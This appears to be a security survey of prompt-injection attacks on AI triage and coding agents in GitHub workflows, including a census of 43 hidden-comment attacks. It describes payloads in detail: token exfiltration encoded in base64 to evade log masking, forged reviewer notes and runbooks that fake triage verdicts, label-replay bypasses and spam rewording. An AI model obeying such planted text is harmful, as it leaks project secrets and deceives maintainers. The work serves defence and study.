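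Khan reported the attack on 21 May 2025. Within two days GitHub had stopped pull requests against Copilot's branches from starting such workflows, and in July it closed the gap between assignment and reading. Khan filed a second report on 22 May, and the problem it described was still unresolved when he retested it on 2 December. He has not published the details, so outsiders can't judge how serious it is.

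### Human approval

An approval gate stops an attack only if the maintainer refuses the run, because once approved, the agent reads the text with all its usual access. The protection therefore depends on whether the maintainer can see what the agent will read and has time to check it.

Khan distinguishes text that most people wouldn't check, such as instructions in an HTML comment or a long web address, from text that nobody could have checked. Anthropic strips HTML comments, invisible characters and several other hiding places from the text that Claude receives, but it warns that new techniques may emerge and advises maintainers to read the raw content first. That advice helps with hidden text but wouldn't have helped with Khan's attack, because the raw content was clean when the maintainer looked.

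An outsider who can't start the agent may also reach it through a privileged user's approval. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q*, an advisory about claude-code-action, describes a flaw that could expose a workflow's secrets when a privileged user ran Claude on an outsider's pull request. The gate correctly identified who called the agent, but someone else had written the pull request.

The other limit on manual approval is developers' attention. Khan predicts, without offering measurements, that developers who approve Copilot's runs all day will tire of it and automate the approvals, perhaps with a quick check by another language model. This seems plausible for triage, where projects adopt an agent because they have too many issues to read.

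Asking for approval later in the process would require less attention. BoostSecurity recommends storing sensitive secrets in a GitHub environment that requires a reviewer, so that a job pauses when it requests one. A triage agent could then label issues unattended, and a person would need to review a job only when it requested a sensitive secret.

### Tying approval to a fixed version

Human approval had this problem before projects used AI agents. An NVIDIA bot copied an outsider's code into the main repository for testing after a maintainer commented "/ok to test". BoostSecurity found that an attacker could replace the code between the comment and the copying. Khan found the same flaw in Google Cloud Build, as he recounts in *Who's SHA is it Anyway*, and GitHub Security Lab found it in an action that GitHub publishes for deploying code.

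NVIDIA addressed this by requiring the maintainer to include the commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the files. If the attacker changes anything, the hash no longer matches. An issue has no commit hash, so a workflow needs another way to guard against edits made after the trigger. It can use the copy of the issue that GitHub recorded in the event, or fetch the current text and stop if anyone has edited it since the trigger.

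Wang and colleagues advise giving the agent only an issue number, but the issue's text can change before the agent fetches it. A project that follows this advice and relies on a caller gate should also check for edits.

Such checks are easy to get wrong. Jupyter, a popular Python project, had a workflow that compared the time of the last code change with the time of the maintainer's comment. BoostSecurity found that the script looked for the time of the code change in the wrong place, received an empty value and silently skipped the comparison. The workflow's check was a fix for an earlier problem, and the researcher who reported that problem had reviewed it. A safer script would have stopped when the value was missing.

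*How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, by Jha, describes a later, subtler version of the same mistake in Claude Code Action. When a maintainer started the agent by applying a label, the action ignored comments posted after that moment. It set the cut-off by searching the issue's history for the last time anyone had applied the label. A collaborator with the triage role couldn't start the agent, but could comment after the maintainer applied the label, then remove the label and apply it again. This moved the cut-off past the comment, which then entered the prompt.

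In Jha's test, the maintainer asked the agent to copy a release-approval value from the discussion into a file. The late comment contained only a value, with no instructions, and the run committed and pushed it. The test used a local stand-in for the model, so it shows that the comment reached the prompt and that the tools could push the result, but not how a real Claude model would behave. Jha works for CodeAnt AI, which sells security testing. Anthropic accepted the report in August 2026 and rated it 7.5. As of 24 August, Jha knew of no confirmed fix.

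Jha recommends carrying the identity of the original event through the whole run, so the action never has to determine afterwards which event started it. Checking that the same person applied the label would help, but that person could have applied it more than once.

None of these fixes protects a triage agent that anyone can start. The outsider writes the hostile text before opening the issue, so even an exact copy of the issue taken when the agent starts already contains it.

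### Two agents behind two gates

A project can instead divide the work between two agents. The weaker one reads every new issue, including those from outsiders, and suggests labels. The stronger one can change code, and it runs only when someone with write access calls it. Outsiders still get their issues sorted, and a successful injection gains an attacker little.

The repository in RyotaK's second attack already had two agents with different gates. The arrangement failed because the weaker agent's token could edit issues that the stronger agent trusted. The weaker agent must therefore be unable to change anything that the stronger agent reads or that the stronger agent's gate checks. The codex labeller only partly meets this requirement, because its second job applies any existing label the model names. If a project used a label to mark issues as approved for a stronger agent, and checked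 only that the label was present, an outsider could get the labeller to approve an issue.

The stronger agent also needs protection from the rest of the discussion, because a maintainer who calls it doesn't control what strangers have written there. Anthropic's action lets a project choose whose comments reach Claude. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a broader filter in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which removes untrusted GitHub content before the agent sees it. The filter suits an agent that works for maintainers, but a triage agent can't use it in its strict form, since the untrusted content includes the issue it has to sort.

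## What attackers have put in public issues

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far to test a system. Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, instead searched GitHub for text that people had already posted to influence AI agents. Their census, completed in November 2026, covers 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. They found 43 attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items.

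### How the search worked

The census draws on the crawl of all new public issues and pull requests from June to September 2026, which holds 95.1 million items. The crawl left out comments and reviews, so the researchers added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events. Most of these date from late August 2025 to May 2026, and those from the following three months are all comments.

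In August 2026 the archive held only about 2 per cent as many issues as the crawl recorded, and it has lacked the text of pull requests since October 2025. Where the two sources overlap, they give similar rates of hidden text aimed at AI in issue bodies, so the archive is better for estimating rates than for counting cases.

Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of GitHub posts for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. In 53 of the false alarms, ordinary English happened to match a phrase. In another 29, someone reporting or discussing a vulnerability had quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of injection detectors and similar filters. A phrase search also misses attacks that use other wording or another language.

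They then searched for hidden text, a method that doesn't depend on wording. Their detector extracted HTML comments from each item, except those inside code blocks, which GitHub displays. A filter removed the routine markers that known bots leave. After this, 4.9 million items (3.4 per cent) still contained hidden text, most of it notes to human editors, disused passages and markers for ordinary software.

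Two language models narrowed these down. A fast model read each item's title and hidden text and flagged anything that might be addressed to an AI agent. It was told to flag doubtful cases too. A stronger model then re-examined the flagged items along with the repository's name, which might reveal a security lab. The text could contain attacks on both models, so the researchers enclosed it in delimiters and told the models never to follow instructions in it.

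The next step dealt with templates. Many projects supply a form that GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request, and the people who write these forms often put guidance in HTML comments. If a form contains an instruction for AI agents, everyone who fills it in appears to have hidden that instruction. The researchers fetched every version of each project's templates since August 2025 and looked for three kinds of match:

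- the two texts were the same, apart from case, punctuation and spacing;
- one contained the other, and the shorter was at least half as long as the longer;
- at least 85 per cent of the distinct words across the two texts appeared in both.

This check removed 60 per cent of what the models had kept. People then reviewed each of the remaining 5,251 items, looking at the full post, the repository and, where necessary, its code.

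| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| After the first model | 34,448 |
| After the second model | 13,141 |
| After the template check | 5,251 |
| After manual review | 2,281 |

The reviewers excluded 1,901 items that were false positives or owners' tests of their own agents. They also excluded 1,028 markers that only conventional programs read or that had no reader they could find, and 11 harmless probes that their authors had declared as security tests. The last 30 exclusions were script injections, which involve no AI agent. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes a script-injection campaign on 1 September 2026 in which at least 83 posts reached 61 repositories within about 45 minutes.

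A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 items, including all 43 attacks, and the reviewers settled disagreements by discussion. The paper gives no figure for how often they disagreed, but the researchers published every finding with a note explaining its label, so others can check the decisions.

### Four uses of hidden text

The same words can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote them and whose agent reads them. A project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. Nakibly and Babo therefore define an attack as text meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. They sort the rest into three other categories.

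| Category | What the text does | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects' own coordination | Directs or passes information between a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Content override | Steers what an agent writes | 374 | 16% |
| Defensive text | Restricts agents, makes them identify themselves or traps them | 345 | 15% |
| Attack | Turns another party's agent against that party | 43 | 2% |

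Content override is mostly mundane. In 43 cases, someone asked an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. A pull request to pandas-stubs, a Python project, contained a complete implementation plan for an AI agent, hidden and marked as invisible to human reviewers. A few projects use hidden text for promotion. For example, screenpipe's includes instructions for agents to add its header to source files even when they are working elsewhere.

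Projects use defensive text mainly to manage the agents that contributors use. OpenHands, which develops coding agents, tells agents not to edit the part of its pull request form that a person should complete. Another project tells any automated agent to add robot emojis to the title of its pull request, which shows maintainers that a machine wrote it. Only 14 of the 345 defensive findings were in issues, where triage agents do most of their reading.

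The overall rate is 16 findings per million items. Nakibly and Babo compare it with roughly 13 per million on the open web, a figure they derive from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026). That study found 15,300 injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, but they were on 11,700 pages. Counting each page once, as the GitHub census does with each item, gives just under 10 per million. The web study also differs in including visible text, so the two rates show only that the practice is about equally uncommon in both places.

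Hidden text aimed at agents is spreading quickly on GitHub, mostly because projects use it for their own coordination, not because of attacks. In the crawl, the overall rate rose from 7.0 findings per million new issues and pull requests in June to 15.4 in September, while the rate for projects' own coordination rose from 1.9 to 10.1. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, which is too few to establish a trend. A single account posted 11 of the June attacks on one day. On the wider web, Google found a 32 per cent increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

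### The 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo list every attack with its goal and the kind of agent it was aimed at. Counting the attacks by goal and agent together is more informative than counting them by either alone. A CI (continuous integration) agent, in the second column, works inside a project's automated builds and tests and can usually run shell commands.

| Goal | Triage agent | CI agent | Code review agent | Any agent | Total |
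|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Hijack the agent for a side job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Forge a verdict | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 43 |

Attackers who wanted secrets told the agent to print its environment variables, open files where projects keep passwords, or send the workflow token to an outside server. Two of them targeted the openai/codex labeller in April 2026. One wrote hidden text, disguised as an update to the labeller's instructions, telling it to contact an outside address and report details of its environment. The labeller's token was read-only, but its job also had an API key.

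The 16 side jobs used an agent's abilities for the attacker's benefit without stealing anything. One account was behind 11 of them, filing the same issue in 11 of its own repositories. The issue required any agent working on it to first star all the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the repository. The intended victims were people who might send an agent to fix the problem. Without this account, the census would contain 32 attacks, and theft of secrets would account for 59 per cent of them instead of 44.

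A subtler hidden task appeared in the repository of a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot turned its users' feature requests into GitHub issues, and the owner had a coding agent implement them. The owner wanted the agent to treat requests as specifications, so an attacker only had to submit one. One request for a new command included a hidden addition that would award the requester a million points whenever anyone used the command, and it asked the agent to keep this secret during review.

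All eight attempts to forge a verdict targeted triage agents, for example with a fake note claiming that someone had already reviewed the issue. An attacker who wants a particular label or a pass from a security check has a reason to go after the agent that issues it.

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic owned the repositories in 19 of the 43 cases, including every attack on a triage agent. These six companies adopted AI triage early and in public, and several of the targeted projects offer rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. The census contains no example of hidden text aimed specifically at a triage agent in a smaller project, perhaps because smaller projects run fewer such agents or attract less interest. The data can't separate these explanations.

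Nine attackers named the agent's real tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow definitions, so they had evidently studied their target. Their attacks were among the 17 on triage agents, and seven of the nine tried to forge a verdict. Anyone can read a public repository's workflow files, so this preparation may have required little more than reading one.

### A bug report with a hidden section

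Thirty-nine of the attacks were in issues and four were in pull requests. They usually began with a plausible visible report, often a short one about a bug or a typo. The attacker then added a hidden HTML comment disguised as a notice from the system or the maintainers. The visible report gave maintainers no reason to delete the issue, and the comment was meant to convince the agent that its task had changed.

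The most elaborate case is issue #28575 in google-gemini/gemini-cli, the repository of Google's command-line coding agent. Its author opened it on 29 July 2026. A maintainer reading the page would have seen a routine bug report saying that the program crashed at startup if the user's API key contained special characters.

The hidden comment addressed the project's duplicate-detection agent by its role and claimed that the agent was now in a special maintenance mode. Its only task, according to the comment, was to check the system by running a command with its shell tool. That command would have done three things:

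1. It would have read the workflow token and encoded it in base64. GitHub masks secrets in its logs by looking for their exact text, so the encoded token would have escaped the mask.
2. It would have stored the result in the workflow's environment, where later steps can read it.
3. It would have given the stored value a name resembling the agent's normal output, a list of duplicate issues.

Any later step that printed or posted the supposed list would then have published the token, so the agent didn't need to send anything out itself. The attack combines a Prompt-to-Agent path, through the shell tool, with a Prompt-to-Script path, through the later step. The attacker had to understand the whole workflow, not just the prompt. The neighbouring issue, #28574, appeared on the same day and contained an attempt to forge a verdict.

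Some attackers also disguised the hidden text. One filed the same request twice in a cryptography project and obscured the characters the second time, apparently to get past a filter.

The census's detector extracted only HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments, so all the hidden text it found there was in that form. Nakibly and Babo argue that they missed little as a result. They also searched the README files, or introductory pages, of two million popular repositories, this time including invisible Unicode characters, white text and text hidden by styling. Of the 107 repositories with hidden text aimed at agents, 105 used HTML comments. But maintainers write READMEs and outsiders write most issues, so attackers might prefer other techniques in issues. HTML comments do have advantages for attackers, because they need no special characters and are already common on GitHub, where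 templates and bots add them.

The README search also found four attacks, but only two distinct texts, as the rest were copies. One text was meant to make visitors' agents buy a cryptocurrency token, and the other told coding agents to run a long series of steps without asking the user to confirm. Unlike attacks in issues, which threaten the project itself, attacks in READMEs put its visitors at risk.

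### Who posts attacks, and what happens to them

Most attackers used established accounts. For the 35 attacks whose accounts still existed in November 2026, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack, and only two accounts were less than a month old. A rule that stopped new accounts from triggering an agent would have blocked very few of these attacks.

Some of the hostile issues probably came from security researchers, though these expose a project as much as an attacker's would. In six cases the stolen data would have gone to services such as webhook.site, which researchers often use to prove that an attack has run. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks, because the services can receive real credentials and real attackers can use them too. They also count issues that tell the agent to execute commands while claiming to be a test, since an attacker could easily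 make the same claim.

Repository owners' accounts posted 13 of the attacks, including the 11 bait issues. Of the other 30, 29 came from accounts with no association to the project and one came from an account that no longer exists. Accounts with no association to the project posted only 95 of the 2,281 findings, so nearly a third of their findings were attacks. Hidden instructions from project members are usually benign, but the overall 2 per cent share of attacks understates the risk of hidden text from strangers.

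When the researchers rechecked all 43 attacks on 10 November 2026, 34 were still online with their hidden text intact, one had changed and eight had disappeared. Seven of the eight were bait issues in repositories that their owner had since deleted. Only one targeted project, microsoft/wassette, had removed the post.

Maintainers had closed some of the surviving issues, but closing an issue leaves its text in place, so any agent that opens it later can still read the hidden instructions. An agent that compares a new report with old ones to detect duplicates may read an attack long after the original run. To prevent this, a maintainer has to delete the issue or edit out the hidden text.

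### Markers that anyone can type

The largest category, which Nakibly and Babo hadn't anticipated, was hidden comments that coordinate a project's own agents. They found these in 178 projects. In marcusquinn/aidevops, for example, several AI workers look for issues to work on. A worker claims an issue by posting a hidden comment with its name, the time and a random number, then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The worker with the earliest claim takes the issue, so two workers don't do the same job. Other projects use hidden comments to record progress, hand tasks over or choose which agent should handle an issue.

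Project insiders wrote 94 per cent of these markers, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3 per cent. But a marker is ordinary text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can post one in the same format. If the agent or script that reads a marker doesn't check who posted it, an outsider can send the project's agents a message that looks internal.

The most tempting markers to forge are the 47, in 10 projects, that record an approval, a change that is ready to merge, or a bypassed check. An outsider who copied one might be able to make unreviewed work look approved. In about a third of the 1,519 cases, a script rather than a language model reads the marker. A forged marker would then need only the right format, not persuasive wording, so a better model would not protect that step.

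Nakibly and Babo did not check whether the programs that read these coordination markers verify their authors, so they can't say how many projects are vulnerable. They also saw no attack that copied a marker in real use. Only one repository, microsoft/agent-framework, had both attacks and coordination markers, and the attacker there invented a format instead of imitating the project's markers.

Nobody has tried it, possibly because the projects that coordinate agents this way are mostly new and obscure, with a median of one GitHub star, while the attacks on triage agents all hit large vendors. This could change as the practice spreads. In the crawl, the number of projects using such markers grew from 11 in June to 69 in September.

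### Attempts that Microsoft observed

In June 2026 Microsoft described prompt injection attempts that its threat researchers had seen in public repositories, in workflows built on several vendors' AI tools. It did not say how many they had seen. One attempt put instructions in an HTML comment inside an issue, which matches the pattern from the census.

Another took place in a fork, or copy, of a major open-source documentation project. An AI bot there responded to every new issue and had tools to search the repository, read its files and open a pull request. The attacker filed what looked like a request to add diagnostic telemetry, meaning code that reports how a site is working. In it, the attacker told the bot to find a certain heading, read the file, add a block of HTML and then open a pull request with the change.

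The bot found the file and added the code, which contained an invisible image tag. If someone had merged the pull request, the documentation site would have run the attacker's script in visitors' browsers and sent the attacker the session tokens that keep those visitors logged in. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test which payloads worked before disclosing or exploiting them.

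The bot's job was to carry out requests, so this attacker could simply make one, without posing as the system or overriding the bot's instructions. Like the hidden reward in the Discord bot's repository, the request was hostile because of what the requested change would do. An agent that could only apply labels could not have produced the poisoned pull request, however convincing the issue was.

Microsoft describes the instructions as part of a disguised feature request. Nakibly and Babo's census would not have counted them if they were visible on the page. It would also have excluded the case if the attacker owned the fork and was attacking only their own bot.

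### Rare attacks and single successes

The count of 43 attacks is a lower bound. The census doesn't count injections in visible text, commit messages, code or the instruction files that some agents read. Its comments come only from the incomplete archive, so finding no attacks there is little evidence of how often attackers use comments. The two models may also have discarded real attacks before anyone could review them.

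The researchers' definition of an attack increases the count, but it doesn't cancel out these gaps. Excluding the 11 bait issues and the six probes that used data-capture services leaves 26 attacks.

The average rate is also a poor guide to the risk at any one project, because attackers choose their targets. The gemini-cli repository received four of the 43 attacks between 7 March and 19 August 2026. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, which advanced by about 7,300 in that repository over the same period. That is roughly one attack per 1,800 items, compared with one in 3.3 million across the census. The gemini-cli rate is rough and somewhat inflated, since the period begins and ends with an attack, but the difference is far too large for that to explain.

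Nakibly and Babo measured what people posted and did not establish whether any of the 43 attacks worked against the live agents. When they replayed the attacks offline, only one of five models, a small and fast one, carried any of them out. But a low success rate may be enough for an attacker, because one success can expose credentials worth far more than the effort of writing an issue. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes a demonstration in which a single issue with hidden text exposed four credentials once someone assigned it to GitHub's Copilot agent.

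## Steering the verdict on spam, duplicates and priority

Some attackers only want a triage agent to return a particular verdict. Eight of the 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census were attempts to forge one. Such attacks don't require access to secrets or a shell, because the agent does its normal job and returns a permitted answer that suits the attacker. Taking away the agent's tools doesn't stop them, and neither does restricting its reply to a fixed list, since the answer the attacker wants is usually on the list.

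An attacker may not need to write instructions to the model, because a misleading report can produce the same wrong verdict. Models also misjudge some honest reports.

### From report to closure

The simplest design is a prompt that lists the possible answers. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a study of software that connects models to tools, includes two such prompts for sorting issues. One lists four categories (bug, feature request, question and other), and the model must return only the best label. The other lists only "bug" and "irrelevant", where "irrelevant" covers reports that are invalid, stale, duplicated, not actionable or not reproducible. An "irrelevant" label may therefore mean that the report is an advertisement, or that it describes a real bug the model classified as not reproducible.

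GitHub's *AI Moderator* checks each new issue or comment with a separate prompt for each kind of unwanted text, and a project can write its own prompts. Its example workflow runs when someone opens an issue or posts a comment, but not when someone edits one. An outsider could therefore file a harmless issue and edit it later to add an advertisement.

An agent finds duplicates by comparing the new issue with old ones. *SPRINT* (2025), a research tool, keeps a repository's issues in a database and measures how similar the new title and description are to each stored issue. *I let the AI close duplicate GitHub issues*, by the developer of a triage agent called DraftCat, describes how DraftCat first looks for an identical title. It then converts the issue into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the vectors of the last 1,000 closed issues. DraftCat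 measures cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and uses a threshold of 0.85.

Projects differ most in what they do with the result:

- GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) announced a feature that suggests up to three matches while someone is still filling in the issue form. That person decides whether to continue.
- Elastic's *Duplicate Issue Detector* posts a comment on the new issue, as does the workflow in Zed's *Comment on potential duplicate bug/crash reports*.
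- LobeHub's agent lists up to three duplicates and warns that the issue will close in three days unless someone comments or gives the warning a thumbs-down.
- A script from OrcaSlicer, a 3D-printing program, labels duplicates and closes them, with a note inviting the author to reopen the issue or file a new one.

A triage agent that applies the wrong label can also cause an issue to be closed. In Anthropic's Claude Code repository, labels such as "invalid" and "autoclose" start a countdown, and a script closes the issue days later. Issue authors originally saw only the label and then the closing comment, so Anthropic added a message explaining what the label means and how long they have to respond.

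The developers of Next.js, a popular web framework, built a more thorough system, described in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026). Their agent reads the discussion, searches related code changes and, when needed, tries to reproduce the bug on several versions. It then looks for evidence against its own conclusion. Its answer includes a confidence score, a reason and links to the evidence. For the original backlog, maintainers reviewed these answers before closing any issues.

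### Accuracy when nobody is attacking

In studies from 2025 and 2026, issue classifiers were a little over 80 per cent accurate. Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, tested six language models on 428 closed issues from 103 JavaScript packages. The models classified each report as a bug in the project itself, a bug caused by something outside it, or not a bug. The best of 18 combinations of model and prompt was right 81.5 per cent of the time.

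Bugs with outside causes were the hardest, with the models misclassifying 50.6 per cent of them across all 18 combinations. The models often identified the right answer first and then rejected it. Two patterns distinguished wrong answers from right ones: mishandling contradictory evidence, and settling on a conclusion first and justifying it afterwards.

Gupta and colleagues then split the decision into two stages, with a model first judging whether the bug was real and then where it came from. This raised the best accuracy to 82.7 per cent. The best results for each stage alone were 87.1 per cent for whether a bug was real and 90.7 per cent for its origin. The first stage matters more for triage, because an agent that gets it wrong may dismiss a real bug.

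Even that figure probably overstates how well a triage agent would perform. The models in the study saw the whole discussion of a closed issue, and the researchers repeated the maintainers' comments in a separate section to make them more noticeable. But an agent that runs when someone opens an issue has no discussion to read.

Other methods score similarly on different data. *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* (2025) trained GPT-3.5, now an old model, to sort issues into bugs, features and questions. The model's average F1 score was 82.8 per cent. F1 combines the share of a category's issues that a classifier finds with the share of its choices of that category that are correct. *Classifying Issues in Open-source GitHub Repositories* (Raaj, Meem and Mim, 2025) used neural networks to assign common labels and reached up to 83.75 per cent accuracy.

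People also mislabel issues. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier review of more than 7,000 issue reports, in which 33.8 per cent of those labelled as bugs did not describe a fault that needed fixing. Some disagreement between a model and a project's existing labels may therefore come from errors in the labels.

*GitBugs* (Patil, 2025) provides more than 150,000 bug reports from nine projects, with separate sets for training and testing duplicate detectors. But a good average score wouldn't show whether an agent should close issues by itself. DraftCat's developer let it close duplicates when its confidence was above 0.95, found that it still made mistakes, and turned the feature off.

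The evidence on issue spam is thinner. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines it as issues unrelated to the repository that contain phishing messages, scams or links to malicious software. The paper uses a small neural network that works from word frequencies, not a language model, and none of the network's scores fell below 89.5 per cent. However, the dataset had only 392 examples for eight kinds of abuse, an average of 49 each, and it was balanced between abusive and ordinary cases, whereas a real queue may contain far less spam.

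### Why the amount of spam matters

Suppose a project receives 1,000 issues, of which 100 are spam. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the spam and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine issues. It therefore removes 95 spam issues and 18 genuine ones, so about one in six of the issues it removes is genuine.

The next table keeps the same classifier and changes only the amount of spam. Counts are rounded to whole issues.

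| Spam among 1,000 issues | Spam removed | Genuine issues removed | Share of removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 7 | 7 | 20 | 25% |

The first row resembles a balanced test set like the one Cheng and colleagues used. *Spam detection in GitHub using ML model* is closer to the last row. It collected more than 70,000 GitHub comments and identified only about 500 as spam. The true share was probably higher because maintainers delete spam quickly, and issues may differ from comments. Still, in a project with little spam, most of the issues a classifier removes could be genuine.

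The two kinds of error also differ in severity. A missed advertisement wastes a few seconds of a maintainer's time, while a wrongly closed bug report can leave a fault in the software for months. A project can reasonably accept a 2 per cent error rate for labels that people can ignore, yet reject the same rate for automatic closures.

### Rewording spam until it passes

People evaded spam filters long before anyone used language models to sort issues. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) covers attacks on older neural filters, including a technique that estimates how strongly each word suggests spam and targets those words. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tests a related attack on language models, which adds "magic words" or whole sentences to spam emails to get them past the filter.

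A subtler attack rewords the text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a way to do this that preserves the meaning but aims to make a language model misclassify the text. Altered spam doesn't always get through, though. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), which tested text-message spam, found GPT-4 highly resistant to alterations. Llama 2, a smaller model, correctly classified 94.9 per cent of the original spam and at least 96.4 per cent of the altered versions.

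Spam is easier to disguise in a GitHub issue than in a text message, which has to mention what it is selling. A spammer can write an issue about a crash in a rarely used feature and put the link where a reader would expect a log file or a demonstration of the bug. The model can't tell from the text alone whether the crash happened. Attackers already use plausible bug reports to hide instructions, according to the census, though the visible text in those cases was meant to reassure people, not to fool a spam classifier.

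Repeated attempts can also get an attacker past a filter that stops most submissions. For example, if each reworded version has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* versions passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 per cent for 20 attempts and 90 per cent for 45.

Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same text again may achieve nothing. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of models that sort security alerts, repeated a run with the models' randomness set to zero, and all 169 verdicts stayed the same. Different versions of one advertisement may also share whatever identifies it as spam. But an attacker can learn from each failure, because labels on a public issue reveal the verdict. Someone checking the issues would easily notice twenty similar ones from one account.

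### Telling the agent what to decide

An attacker can try to supply the classifier's verdict directly. On 18 July 2026 someone filed issue #7177 in microsoft/agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. It looked like an ordinary report but contained a hidden note to the project's triage classifier. In the note, the attacker claimed that someone had already reviewed the issue, and instructed the classifier to allow triage and report that the gate had passed. The workflow's gate checked those values, so the attacker was trying to make the classifier let through an unsuitable issue, which it was there to keep out.

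According to Nakibly and Babo, the three issues filed in Azure/azure-sdk-for-js on 20 August each contained a fake runbook, a set of operating procedures, with instructions for the agent to change the labels on a separate pull request and conceal the change. An attacker could use this to alter how a project handles somebody else's work, or to make a pull request look approved if the project marks approval with labels. The codex labeller would have blocked the label change because its script takes the issue number from GitHub's record of the event. An agent that can choose which issue or pull request to edit lacks this protection.

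The remaining four cases targeted two Google projects and Anthropic's claude-code-action. The attempt on claude-code-action (issue #1740) used a forged maintainer note. When Nakibly and Babo replayed all eight cases offline, one small model followed four of them, including the Azure runbook and this note. It followed only four of the 19 attacks that tried to steal secrets.

A false claim of earlier review can exploit a triage agent that has learned to trust maintainers. Gupta and colleagues gave maintainers' comments extra prominence because these often contain the most reliable evidence about an issue. They identified these comments by the role that GitHub records for each account, which an outsider can't forge by writing something in an issue. An agent that recognises maintainers only by what the text claims lacks this check.

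The same attack works against classifiers outside GitHub. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tested forged answers inserted into news articles, encyclopedia entries and questions from the public. Some were written as editors' notes confirming the article's category, and others imitated the classifier's own structured output or an earlier turn in the conversation. Hijacked answers often had different confidence scores from genuine ones, but the difference was not reliable enough to block the attack, so a project that acts only on high-confidence verdicts is still exposed.

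Crude instructions can also fail or backfire. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* planted phrases such as "classify as benign" in security alerts. In the harshest test, which put injected text in every field the attacker could write, a small Gemini model closed one case because of the text and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. A stronger model, Gemini 4, closed none and rated the tampered cases as malicious. The study describes fixed phrases as a weak test, and the forged notes on GitHub were better adapted to their targets.

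### Burying a report or pushing it up the queue

An attacker may care more about someone else's issue than their own. For example, someone exploiting a bug benefits if the project closes the report describing it. Nakibly and Babo describe no attempt to get another person's genuine report closed as spam or a duplicate. The closest case is the Azure issues, which tried to relabel someone else's pull request. The methods below are therefore inferred from how the agents work.

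An attacker can exploit duplicate detection by filing a vague issue that resembles a real bug, perhaps with an error message that other users are likely to report. When a user later files a careful report, the agent marks it as a duplicate of the attacker's issue. If the project then closes the attacker's issue because it lacks detail, the real bug has no open report. The attacker's text contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would find nothing. In a system like DraftCat, which compares new issues with closed ones, later reports could still be marked as duplicates of the attacker's issue after maintainers had closed it.

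An attacker can also comment on the genuine report. The Next.js agent reads the whole discussion, so a comment could falsely claim that a recent version fixed the bug or that the behaviour is intentional. The agent is well defended against a bare claim, since it checks whether fixes landed and can run the code. It also cannot act outside its sandbox, and its developers told it to ignore instructions in issues. But a read-only agent can still wrongly recommend closing a report. For the backlog review, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that followed four forged verdicts in Nakibly and Babo's replay, although the Next.js team set it to reason for much longer.

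Honest reporters can be harmed even when nobody is attacking the system. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied 1,786 pull requests that projects had marked as AI slop. In 117 cases, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the change looked AI-generated, and in another 54, a bot gave only that reason. Appearance is weak evidence, though some of these decisions may have been right. A person who uses AI to tidy up an accurate bug report could trigger the AI-text check in GitHub's moderator, even though reports involving AI have become more likely to be confirmed.

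Inflating priority is simpler because the person who files an issue usually supplies most of the evidence about its severity. They can claim that a cosmetic fault destroys data or affects every customer. *SPRINT* predicts severity from the issue report, and AI tools connected to GitHub can now set an issue's priority field directly. People exaggerated bug reports long before AI triage, and a maintainer who reads the issue can correct its priority. The harm is greater if a high priority wakes an engineer at night or sends the issue to a more powerful agent.

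### Flooding the queue

Each new issue uses some of a project's computing budget and its maintainers' attention, and the person who files it supplies neither. By default, GitHub's moderator runs three prompts on a single junk comment. Zed's workflow stops each run after five minutes and cancels an unfinished run when another starts for the same issue. This limits the machine time spent on one issue, but 1,000 issues could still take up to 83 hours.

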